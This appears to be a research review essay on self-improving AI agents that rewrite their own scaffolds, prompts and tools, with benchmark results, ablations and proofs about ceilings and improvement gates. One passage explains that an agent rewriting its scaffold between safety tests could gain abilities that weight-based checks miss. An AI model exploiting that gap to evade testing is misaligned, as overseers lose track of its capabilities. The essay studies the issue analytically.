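The success rate on the test tasks rose in ten of the 16 lineages. This alone is weak evidence, since 16 coin flips give ten or more heads 23% of the time. The differences between methods are more informative. The paper reports how much each group of tasks contributed to the overall gain, so dividing that contribution by the group's share of the tasks gives the change within the group. The table shows these changes in percentage points, averaged over each method's four lineages.

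| Method | Training tasks | Test tasks | Another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +5.8 | +5.1 | −0.4 |
| HyperAgents | +5.5 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| A-Evolve | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| GEPA | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

AHE kept nearly all of its gain on unseen tasks from the same benchmark, and HyperAgents kept about a third. The other two methods had almost no gain to keep. They lowered the test score in all four lineages where they could edit only the outside of Codex, and raised it in three of the four where they could edit source code. A single lineage's result can vary by 3 or 4 points by chance, so the averages are more reliable.

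The last column shows results for agents evolved on banking tasks and tested on τ²-bench, an earlier set of customer-service tasks, and for agents evolved on Terminal-Bench and tested on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. Success rates rose in seven lineages and fell in nine, the average change was about zero, and even AHE no longer showed a gain.

Agents also did worse on some tasks even when their average success rate rose. Each of the 16 final agents failed all eight attempts at one or more tasks that its starting agent had solved at least once. In one banking lineage, the success rate rose by 5.2 points. The final agent solved 13 tasks that its starting agent had never solved, but it failed every attempt at 10 that its starting agent had solved.

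### A fault that many tasks share

HarnessBank reports much larger gains. Its task agent runs on Qwen3.6-27B, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the agent's failures and edits its scaffold. The search first runs each edited scaffold on a sample of the training tasks. It checks that the new code ran and that the improvement over the parent scaffold is at least 1.96 times its standard error. It then runs the edits that pass on the full training set, and uses the test set only at the end.

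| Benchmark | Gain on training tasks | Gain on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | +6.3 | +9.3 |
| LiveCode, programming | +21.0 | +13.7 |
| Omni-MATH, mathematics | +12.7 | +11.7 |
| BrowseComp+, web research | +16.1 | +13.9 |
| GDPval, office work | +8.4 | +9.2 |
| AppWorld, tasks in apps | +17.8 | +15.4 |
| SWE-bench | +13.9 | +5.1 |

The SWE-bench test has only 26 tasks, so its gain could easily be due to chance. The gains on the other six benchmarks are statistically significant. The average gain across all seven was 13.7 points on the training tasks and 11.2 on the test tasks.

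The gains seem to carry over to unseen tasks because a single kind of failure accounted for 49% to 88% of the starting agent's failures on five benchmarks. Often the model used up its whole allowance on reasoning and returned nothing. The evolved scaffold detects this and queries the model again with reasoning switched off. Unseen tasks are as likely to trigger this failure as training tasks, so the fix works on both.

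An edit that helps one model may not help another. On AppWorld, the edit that helped Qwen3.6-27B raised a larger Qwen model's score by only 0.2 points, because the larger model's failures came from careless mistakes. On Omni-MATH, where both models reasoned for too long, the same edits raised their scores by 11.7 and 11.0 points. They did not help Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned too little.

Luo and colleagues also compared HarnessBank with DGM and GEPA on five benchmarks. HarnessBank had a significant test gain on four, DGM on one and GEPA on none. But DGM and GEPA had to use Qwen3.6-27B as their editor, while HarnessBank used Claude Opus 4.8, so some of its lead may come from the better editor.

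The search on Terminal-Bench stopped after ten rounds when it used the strict check on improvements. Without the check, it ended with an equally good agent but kept accepting edits that did nothing and ran until its limit of 20 rounds. A search that accepts small gains without such a check can therefore appear to be improving long after it has reached a plateau.

### One scaffold for several benchmarks

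Another way to discourage narrow edits is to draw the tasks from several fields. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) started with a 49-line scaffold and gave it 60 tasks per round, 12 from each of five benchmarks. After each of the five rounds, the same model, running in the same scaffold, read the records and rewrote the scaffold. No task appeared twice.

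On held-out tasks from the five benchmarks, the average score rose by 5.3 points with GLM-5.3 and by 5.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of one another. The evolved scaffolds did about as well as Claude Code and Codex, the human-built scaffolds Xu compared them with.

Xu's search accepted every edit that ran, without checking whether it raised the score. Selection therefore can't explain the gain, so the edits must have helped on average. In DGM's logs, by contrast, the average edit had no clear effect. A strong model that starts from 49 lines, with no limit on output length, can apparently find useful changes without filtering them by score.

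Weaker models couldn't do this reliably. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2. Luna had made its scaffold delete old messages in long conversations, which sometimes removed the user's request. The agent then repeated its work. Luna treated the repetition as wasted effort and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved scaffold beat the starting scaffold by an average of 12.5 points on five benchmarks that were not part of the search. Almost all of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The starting scaffold had crashed on 65 of those tasks because search results were too long for the model, and the evolved scaffold shortened them. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, which may be due to chance.

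A small set of training tasks doesn't always lead to overfitting. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, Borthwick (2026) evolved agents for two tasks, using 100 training examples for data-science programming and 66 for finding scientific papers. Each round used a fresh random batch of 20 or 14 examples, respectively, and Borthwick instructed the editor to treat performance on unseen problems as the real goal. Borthwick tested four runs at five points, from the starting agent to the final one, on 900 held-out programming problems and 267 held-out paper-finding problems. In all four runs, the score rose at every step.

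But the cost per problem also rose at every step. The agents could call any of nine models as long as they stayed near a target price, so these runs did not keep the model fixed, and some of the improvement came from spending more. A paper-finding run restricted to GPT-5.4-mini still ended at 0.493, compared with 0.510 for the best agent that could use all nine.

### Does a fixed benchmark cause the plateau?

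Once an agent solves most of the tasks within its reach, a fixed benchmark can no longer distinguish a slightly better child from its parent. If this is why gains level off, replacing solved tasks with harder ones should help.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote both the proofs and the changes to the agent. The starting agent attempted each proof once and never revised it.

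One run kept the same 76 problems for 15 generations. In the other, after each generation, if the best agent had solved more than 30% of the set, the search retired up to six problems that every agent in that generation had solved. It replaced each with a harder problem if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the problems at the retired problem's difficulty level, and otherwise with a new problem at that level.

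On 244 held-out competition problems, the starting agent solved 12.7%. The best agent from the changing set solved 45.1%, and the best from the fixed set solved 32.0%. The 13-point gap between these two agents is too large to be due to luck on the test.

But the comparison uses only one run of each kind. Li and colleagues also tested nine agents from the run with the changing set and only two from the other, so the first run had more chances to produce a high score. A second pair of runs might well have come out differently, since agents within a single run varied so much. For example, the agent tested from generation 9 of the run with the changing set solved only 11.9%, less than the starting agent.

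The timing also counts against the explanation. In the changing run, an agent from generation 2 already solved 38.9% of the held-out problems, more than either agent from the fixed run. By then, the search could have replaced at most 12 of the 76 problems, so most of the lead appeared before the benchmark had changed much. From generation 2 to generation 15, the best held-out score rose by 6 points, which is not far outside what chance could produce. Harder problems may have helped, but this run also levelled off.

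Li and colleagues estimate that the problem set became 3.17 times as hard. To get this figure, they retest the best agent after each change to the set and multiply the difficulty by the agent's old score divided by its new one. The best agent's old score is likely to include some luck, so its new score will tend to be lower even if the problems are no harder. A bias of 8% per generation would by itself produce a factor of 3.17 over 15 generations.

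A true ceiling is an unlikely explanation for either run's plateau. Goedel-Architect, a human-designed system that uses a different model, solves 99.2% of the same test problems. It divides a proof into smaller results and then combines them. The evolved agents kept trying this approach, but it scored worse than repairing a whole proof, so the search dropped it. Only finished proofs counted toward the score, so a partly built method for dividing proofs earned no credit.

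### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main experiments. The last column gives the change in score on held-out tasks, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Model solving the tasks | What the editor could change | Search tasks | Held-out tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarwinX, TerminalWorld | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompts, tools and code | 94 | 41 from the same benchmark | +7.3 |
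| DarwinX, browsing | GPT-5.5 | Prompts, tools and code | 300 invented | 1,260 in the same applications | +49.5 |
| Learning from failures | Ten models | Memory, skills and guidance | Up to 200, or 800 in one test | 27 to 134 per test | Mostly zero or negative |
| *Beneath the Surface* | GPT-5.4 | Source code, or the outer layer only | About 70 | 20 or 27 from the same benchmark | −0.4 to +5.1 by method |
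| HarnessBank | Qwen3.6-27B | Prompts, knowledge, control code and settings | 101 for SWE-bench | 26 for SWE-bench, 168 for AppWorld | +5.1 to +15.4 |
| Five benchmarks at once | GPT-5.6 Sol | The whole scaffold | 300 | 29 to 100 per benchmark | +5.0 |
| Lean proofs, changing set | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Workflow, prompts and tools | 76 at a time | 244 competition problems | +32.4 |

The quality of the starting scaffold probably explains most of the variation. Agents that started with an obvious fault gained the most, such as a coding agent new to browsers or a proof agent that never revised its work. Such faults affect both old and new tasks. This explanation also fits the transfer of scaffolds that DGM and AIDE² evolved from simple agents.

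The strength of the model matters, but it can't explain the conflicting results, because the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained 5 points in Xu's experiment and lost 7 when it learned from failures in the online shop. It could see scores and rewrite code in Xu's experiment, but in the shop it saw no scores and mainly changed written guidance. Either difference could be responsible. Written guidance does have limits, since GEPA, which edits only prompts, found no improvement in 47 attempts on the programming problems where Qwen3.6-27B ran out of room for its reasoning.

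Searching with more tasks does not always produce larger gains on unseen ones. Borthwick's agents improved on new problems after training on 66 examples, while 800 failures did not produce steady gains on household tasks. How often a search reuses its tasks, and whether it includes a check that the winning candidates did not score well by chance, may matter more than the number of tasks.

How much the new tasks differ from the original ones has a clearer effect. In *Beneath the Surface*, gains persisted on new tasks from the same benchmark but averaged zero on a different benchmark. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, where agents in simulated trading wrote skills from experience. Across five methods of improving skills, the average gain was 0.80 in the benchmark's own units when only the market data were new, and 0.02 when the form of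 the observations or the behaviour of the other traders also changed.

Some of the disagreement is noise. With AHE and GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, *Beneath the Surface* found test gains of 8.0 points for mini-SWE-agent and 2.7 for Codex, while the earlier experiment with separate training and test tasks found no gain. That experiment allowed five rounds instead of 20, which may have mattered. But chance can move each of the two gains by 3 or 4 points and the earlier result by about 5, so a true gain of 4 points would fit all three.

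## Experiments without an outside score

A search that never sees benchmark scores can't overfit to them, but it needs some other way to decide which changes to keep. One option is to let the model decide by trying out a new version of itself or reading the new version's code. This works much better for code than for general instructions.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before every conversation. Each run started with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and wrote down what it found. It could then commit the draft, discard it, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help.

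The task had three versions. One set no goal and said that doing nothing was also fine. Another asked the model to make itself happier, and the third asked it to create a better version of itself, with "better" left for the model to define. Each model ran each version three times, for a total of 54 runs, each normally limited to 20 rounds.

| Model | Runs it declared finished | Prompts committed per run | Test conversations per round | Drafts rejected |
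|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 14.1 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 18.4 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 2.7 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 5.3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 2.8 | 4% |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and less on the instruction. This fits the two Claude models, which always stopped, and GPT-4o, which stopped in only 11% of its runs. But the instruction mattered a great deal for the four non-Claude models, which stopped on their own in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 runs about happiness and 1 of 12 runs about improvement. Three of the 12 improvement runs, all by Grok-4, hit a technical limit after 18 or 19 rounds and might otherwise have stopped later.

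### Stopping, drifting and improving

A model stops when it finds nothing more to change in its prompt, though improvement may still be possible. If it continues, its answers may improve, or the prompt may drift from round to round while the answers get no better or worse.

GPT-4o's prompts drifted without reaching a stopping point. Stroganov extended one of its improvement runs from 20 rounds to 101 to see whether it would eventually stop, and it didn't. The prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words long, although in GPT-4o's improvement runs about 30% of a prompt's distinct words were typically new each round. The 50th prompt kept all eight sections of the 49th and mainly swapped adjectives and headings, so that "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering". GPT-4o called this a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 tended to add words instead. In one round it added "health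 literacy" to a list and described the result as a genuine step forward.

Stroganov then audited the improvement runs to see whether the committed changes had made the answers better. In each of 76 comparisons, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a verdict counted only if both judgments agreed. Gemini was no longer available for the audit.

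The table separates a model's first prompt, which replaced an empty one, from its later changes. Each cell gives the number of comparisons in which the new prompt was better, worse, or neither.

| Model | First prompt | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
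| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 |
| All | 9 / 5 / 2 | 9 / 11 / 40 |

Later changes made the answers better in 9 comparisons and worse in 11, so there is no sign of improvement after the first prompt. The Claude models did well mainly because of their first prompts. They made too few later changes for the audit to show whether they stopped at the right time or too early. GPT-5.1 may have made itself worse. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred GPT-5.1's answers under the older prompt, which were shorter and more focused.

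In GPT-4o's row, the verdict flipped with the order in all 20 comparisons. A judge guessing at random would flip about half the time, so the chance of 20 flips in a row would be about one in a million. GPT-4o must have been choosing by position. It therefore couldn't judge its own changes, and a better judge might have found differences. Stroganov did not test any of the prompts on an outside benchmark.

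Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations and found no mention that a test result might be due to chance. If a new prompt gives the better answer 60% of the time, a model would need about 190 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 held fewer than three test conversations per round. The Claude models held 14 to 18, which is enough to notice a serious fault but not a modest gain.

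### ELITE: combining edits by reading their code

A coding agent is easier to judge than a set of general instructions, because some of its faults are visible in the code. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe a system called ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate) that relies on this. The team includes Schmidhuber and other developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). Each of ELITE's ten rounds has four steps:

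1. The model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. Each proposal names a limitation, a way to fix it, and the conditions for counting the fix as complete.
2. The agent carries out each proposal on a separate copy of the same parent. Scripts check that each child's code compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files.
3. The agent reads a summary of every valid child and the full code of the most promising ones. It looks for changes that work together, overlap or conflict, and rewrites a compatible set as a single edit to the parent.
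4. A stricter set of scripts checks that the combined agent calls its tools correctly and finishes some simple scenarios. If it fails, the parent goes on to the next round.

In two cases, a careful programmer could have decided how to combine the children's changes without running a benchmark. In one round, the parent's shell tool didn't report whether a command had failed, and it timed out on very long outputs. One child added the exit code that signals failure, but still timed out. Another could read 100,000 lines of output but didn't return the exit code. The combined agent did both. In the other case, a child had changed the editing tool to accept inexact matches. When asked to replace "timeout_s", which wasn't in the file, it replaced "timeout_ms". The combined version ignored only differences in spaces at the ends of lines.

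### Results against DGM and HGM

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with new runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and HGM, all from the same starting agent. DGM and HGM used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches, while ELITE received no task results. The table gives averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in per cent. The SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot columns each cover 50 tasks that none of the searches used.

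| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE finished less than one task behind DGM and less than two behind HGM. DGM and HGM used those 60 tasks for selection, while ELITE had them held out, so the comparison if anything favours DGM and HGM. On the other two benchmarks, ELITE clearly improved, while DGM and HGM gained almost nothing. ELITE's three runs scored between 72% and 74% on SWE-bench Verified, and DGM's scored between 62% and 64%. The gap is consistent across runs, although all 50 Verified tasks come from two projects.

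With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE's average on SWE-bench Pro rose from 33.3% to 45.6%, below DGM's 50.0% and HGM's 48.3%. ELITE again scored highest on the other two benchmarks, but DGM and HGM had only one run each.

ELITE was also much faster and cheaper. With DeepSeek, a run took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for DGM and 16 hours and $30 for HGM. The budgets weren't matched, and part of the time saving comes from writing seven edits in parallel, while DGM wrote one at a time. Most of the cost difference must come from skipping the roughly 800 task attempts that DGM and HGM each made.

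### How much benchmark selection adds

After one of the DeepSeek runs had finished, Ren and colleagues scored its agents on the 60 Pro tasks. The first successful round raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four further accepted updates brought it to 86.7%, though the score dipped twice. The other five rounds changed nothing, either because the model failed to produce usable proposals or because the combined agent failed its checks. More than 80% of the gain came from one update. The other 5 points correspond to three tasks and could be due to chance.

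In that first successful round, six of the seven children scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, so any of those six would have done about as well as the combined agent. The seventh scored 3.3%. It is surprising that six separate edits each added about 17 points or more to the starting agent's 60.0%. Like DGM's original starting agent, this one could only rewrite whole files, and its file viewer cut off text after 10,000 characters, so several edits may have removed the same obstacle in different ways. The starting agent's score may also have been low partly by chance.

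Other versions of the search give a rough idea of what the benchmark scores contribute.

| How the next agent is produced | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit per round | 81.7 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Seven edits, and the model picks one | 83.3 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Seven edits, and scores on 30 Pro tasks pick one | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| Seven edits combined (ELITE) | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
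| ELITE without the checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the score rose by 21.7 points with one edit per round and no choice among children, and by 31.7 points with a choice among seven children based on their scores. About two thirds of the largest gain therefore needed no benchmark selection. Picking a child by score instead of asking the model to pick added 8 points on SWE-bench Pro, but almost nothing on average on the other two benchmarks. The first three rows come from single runs, so differences of a few tasks between them mean little.

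The average edit in ELITE's first successful round helped a lot, even counting the broken child, whereas the average edit in DGM's original logs did not. ELITE used a newer model, which may write better edits. It also asked the model to fix limitations it could see in the code, rather than to address a single failed task. The experiments don't separate these two possible causes.

### What remains of outside feedback

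ELITE used no benchmark scores, but it relied on checks that people wrote. Without these checks, the agent ended up no better on SWE-bench Pro than it had started and much worse on the other two benchmarks. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined, the first set of checks rejected seven children, six by mistake and one for changing a file it wasn't allowed to touch. The stricter final checks rejected two of seven combined agents, one for making tool calls in the wrong order and one for making too many. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from the final checks.

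The instructions also contain human advice, for example to keep the agent's work bounded and to avoid making several full passes over a task. The model has learned from a great deal of human code, probably including other coding agents. Ren and colleagues also report results with three, five, seven and nine edits per round, and their default of seven has the best average. Benchmark scores may therefore have influenced the design of the search, even though they were not available during any run.

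### Live-SWE-agent: tools that last for one task

An agent can also change itself while it works on a task and get feedback from that task. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. They told the model it could write scripts to use as its own tools, and after every command they reminded it to consider whether a new tool would help.

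The tools were often simple. One edited files and printed a warning if the text to be replaced wasn't there. The standard shell command fails silently in that case, so the agent can proceed as if it had changed the file. Other tools suited a single problem, such as a script that displayed library catalogue records stored in a binary format. It would have been hard to predict that this script would be useful.

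Tool-building raised the score on the full SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 3 to 4 points with three other models. In a test on 50 problems, Claude scored 62% without tool-building, 64% when only the opening instructions mentioned it, and 76% with the reminders as well. The reminders seem to help, but the 14-point gain over no tool-building is probably an overestimate, since the same comparison on all 500 problems gave less than 5 points. Tool-building hurt a weak model, GPT-5 Nano, which fell from 44% to 14% because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

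Xia and colleagues also report 65.0% on the 60 problems where HGM reached 56.7%. But HGM started from a much weaker scaffold, so the difference is little evidence of which way of improving an agent is better.

Live-SWE-agent adapts to each problem but discards its tools afterward, so it begins the last problem with the same scaffold as the first. Xia and colleagues suggest trying to keep the tools, which might help, but they warn that too many can confuse an agent. A script for library records is also useless on most other projects. With Claude, the whole method added about 12 cents per problem, or $60 over all 500, so reusing tools could not save much money. Keeping them would be worthwhile mainly if it helped the agent solve more problems, which is also the aim of the usual search over scaffolds.

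### How instructions change the gains

An agent that can see its score still has to choose what to try next. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested how much this choice matters. In each run, Claude Opus 5 improved a program for one of six tasks, such as packing circles into a square or playing the game 2048. It worked for 15 iterations of up to half an hour each, and only the files it saved carried over between them. The agent could see its score on development data. After the run, a separate program scored every saved version on data the agent had not seen. The agent could not change its own scaffold or instructions.

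The instructions included a statement of values of about 135 words, based on Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of human values. The "openness" statement told the agent to keep several approaches alive and to prefer a bold rewrite to a safe adjustment. The "conservation" statement told it to take the smallest well-tested step and reuse what already worked. Other versions used one of two other sets of values, an irrelevant text about topics like rain and birdsong, or a control statement that the agent had no values. Liang and colleagues ran each version ten times on each task.

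Openness had the highest average hidden score on five of the six tasks. Across all tasks, a run with openness beat a run without values about 69% of the time, while a run with conservation did so about 37% of the time. The irrelevant text made no clear difference overall. Openness and conservation differed most on a programming-contest problem, where every openness run beat every conservation run. All the conservation programs kept a search based on columns, while all the openness programs had moved to other methods.

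It isn't surprising that an agent improves less when its instructions describe a solved problem as "done", but the result matters for interpreting plateaus. The runs had the same model, number of iterations and visible score, and ended at different levels because of a short piece of text, so the lower level can't have been the most the model could achieve.

The effect also depended on how much the agent could change. In 2048, average scores differed much less between statements when the agent could only tune a fixed game-playing engine than when it could rewrite the whole program. With the cheaper Claude Haiku, the advantage of openness disappeared, and the programs hardly improved under either set of values.

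In another experiment on the programming-contest problem, Liang and colleagues let the agent revise its values in every iteration. The differences between the versions shrank to about a third of their previous size. Runs that began with conservation did better than before, but runs that began with openness did worse. The value statements usually grew to several times their original length and became specific to the task. The agent could improve poor instructions, but it also revised good ones that it should have left alone.

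### When a model's own judgment is enough

Self-judgment works when one look at the code or one command can settle whether a change is right, as when a shell tool fails to return the exit code. Such faults are common in simple scaffolds, which helps to explain ELITE's large first step, but they can also remain in established ones. In a single run that started from mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, ELITE's score on the 60 Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3% over six accepted updates. It also gained four tasks on Verified and three on Polyglot.

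Experimenting without an outside score works poorly when a change helps on some tasks and hurts on others, because only many trials can show whether it helps overall. Most changes to a general system prompt have such mixed effects, as do many later edits to a scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, scaffold evolution without access to the tests brought no gain.

A search could let the model choose the edits and run a benchmark only on agents it is about to adopt. Scoring the five accepted agents in ELITE's DeepSeek run on all 60 tasks would take 300 attempts, compared with 810 for DGM's search. This check would protect the early progress, because it would easily catch an agent as badly broken as the one that scored 3.3%. It would not reliably detect a gain of two or three tasks, so it would not show whether the later rounds added anything.

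## Mathematical results on ceilings and drift

A finished run can't show what another thousand rounds would have changed. Several papers from 2026 therefore work out mathematically what must happen to any self-improving system, whatever its model or benchmark. Most of the proofs are short, and a computer has checked several of them, but it is hard to decide how much of a real agent they describe.

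### The gains left in a bounded score

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, begin with a quality score that lies between 0 and 1. Let V₀ be the present score, and suppose that round t raises the expected score by at least ηₜ. The score after any number of rounds is at least V₀ plus all the gains so far, and it can't exceed 1, so

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

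An agent that scores 0.70 out of 1 has 0.30 left to gain. If every round adds at least 0.02, the run can last at most 0.30/0.02 = 15 rounds. A longer run is possible only if some rounds add less than 0.02.

This proof assumes nothing about language models beyond the gains themselves, so it applies to any benchmark scored in per cent. For the same reason, it explains little about particular runs. It doesn't restrict when the gains come, so a run could stay level for fifty rounds and then jump by 20 points. It also doesn't explain why SICA stopped improving at around 50% on its SWE-bench problems, since the score could still have risen by almost 50 points.

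The limit of 1 also applies to the score, not necessarily to the agent's ability. Suppose an edit raises an agent's accuracy on each step of a job from 99% to 99.9%. Its score on a benchmark of single steps rises by only 0.009, but its success rate on jobs that need 100 correct steps in a row rises from 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. An agent's score on one benchmark can therefore nearly level off while its success rate on longer jobs still rises substantially.

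Some scores, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second, have no upper limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect plateaus there too, because the remaining problems get harder and the search starts to overfit or exploit the score. They say they haven't proved this.

Their experiments show the expected slowdown but not its cause. They had two Claude models revise their own patches for 55 SWE-bench Lite problems over four rounds. With the stronger model, Sonnet, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 15.6 percentage points to 6.8 and then 2.9. But solved problems count as zero gain in every later round, which pulls the average down. Among Sonnet's runs that could still improve, the share that improved fell much less steeply, from about 42% to 22%.

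They also examined 401 programming sessions with AI at a software company, in which successive commits changed less and less code. A similar decline appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools existed. Making large changes first and small corrections later may simply be how people and agents edit code.

### A frozen model in a changing scaffold

To apply the argument to self-modifying agents, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a system as a pair (W, C), where W is the model's frozen weights and C is the scaffold. They make two assumptions:

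- Changes to C can enlarge the set of results the agent can reach, even though W stays the same.
- There is a best quality, V\*(W), that no scaffold the model can construct will exceed.

If V\*(W) exists, the bounded-score argument applies with V\*(W) in place of 1, and the agent's total future gain is at most V\*(W) − V₀. A larger gain would require changing the weights.

Improvement toward this ceiling need not be smooth. Their example is an agent that can't tell whether its patches work because a test sometimes fails for unrelated reasons. The agent writes a small script that runs the relevant code in isolation, and keeps the script for later rounds. It can now check patches it couldn't check before, although the model is the same.

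Suppose the current scaffold can reach at most 0.60 and V\*(W) is 0.80. The gains shrink as the agent approaches 0.60, so the curve looks like a plateau. If a new script then raises the reachable score to 0.75, the agent has another 0.15 to gain, and the curve can jump.

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-5.6 Terra got stuck on a level when it could change only its memory, but finished the game when it could write tools. This somewhat supports the assumption that scaffold changes can let an agent solve tasks it otherwise couldn't, though the agent might eventually have finished the game by changing only its memory.

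The assumption of a ceiling is harder to assess because nobody knows how to calculate the highest reachable score, V\*(W), for a real model. V\*(W) always exists if the score can't exceed 1, but it is informative only if it lies well below 1.

In practice, the ceiling depends on how many attempts the model gets and on the tests, as well as on the model's weights. A model that samples its output at random could, with unlimited attempts, write almost any short program, including one that solves the tasks without the model's help. Gödel Agent did something like this in the Game of 24, when it stopped asking GPT-3.5 for answers and wrote a search program instead.

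Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment to test whether scaffolds extend the range of tasks a frozen model can solve. One model would attempt a fixed set of tasks with four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. The researchers would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts. If that share were the same with every scaffold, the added tools would not have extended the range. The measure can't fully distinguish an impossible task from one that the agent solves once in a thousand attempts, but it is much better than a single score.

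The possibility of a jump matters for safety testing. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already call for tests with good scaffolds, but they mostly schedule new tests after further training. An agent that rewrites its scaffold between two tests could gain abilities without triggering a new test, and checking that the weights are unchanged would not reveal the gain.

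### Choosing among several agents

The same paper proves that running several agents with different scaffolds and keeping the best answer has the same ceiling as the best single agent. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a team should upgrade its model before adding more agents.

The theorem is correct but easy to misread. Its ceiling is the highest quality of any single piece of work, not an average over tasks. Suppose one agent can solve only task A and another can solve only task B. Each scores 50% on a benchmark of the two tasks, but choosing the better answer to each task gives 100%. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the benchmark score of a group of specialists if a test can identify the right answers.

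Without such a test, the group might take a majority vote, which fails on any task that at least half of its members get wrong. In the SWE-bench Lite experiment, at least half of the 30 agents built from the two Claude models were wrong on 23 of 55 tasks (42%). The agents differed only in their model, random variation and what they learned about earlier attempts. More varied agents might do better.

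### Which searches for improvement are computable

The bounded-score argument assumes that improvements occur. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic procedure can recognise them. They treat the current agent p and a proposed agent q as computer programs. A gate reads both and must always finish with a decision to accept or reject q. They want the gate to have two properties:

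- Soundness: every candidate it accepts is truly better.
- Completeness: it accepts every candidate that is truly better.

They prove that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else for all programs. Let a program's true score be 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and let p be a program that scores 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on p and q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement.

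The same problem arises for a search procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, even if the procedure can read the code that generates the list. Letting the gate make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time doesn't help either.

A gate can easily achieve soundness alone, by rejecting every change, or completeness alone, by accepting every change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is sound because it requires a proof of each improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate with this requirement must miss infinitely many real improvements.

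The result is different when time and the number of proposals are limited. Suppose the search considers at most B proposals, allows a fixed number of steps to generate each one, and scores each with a time limit of T steps. It can then try each in turn and return the first that scores higher than p. This search always finishes, never returns a candidate that scores lower than p, and finds an improvement if one is among the proposals. The program q no longer causes a problem, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself and would exceed its own time limit.

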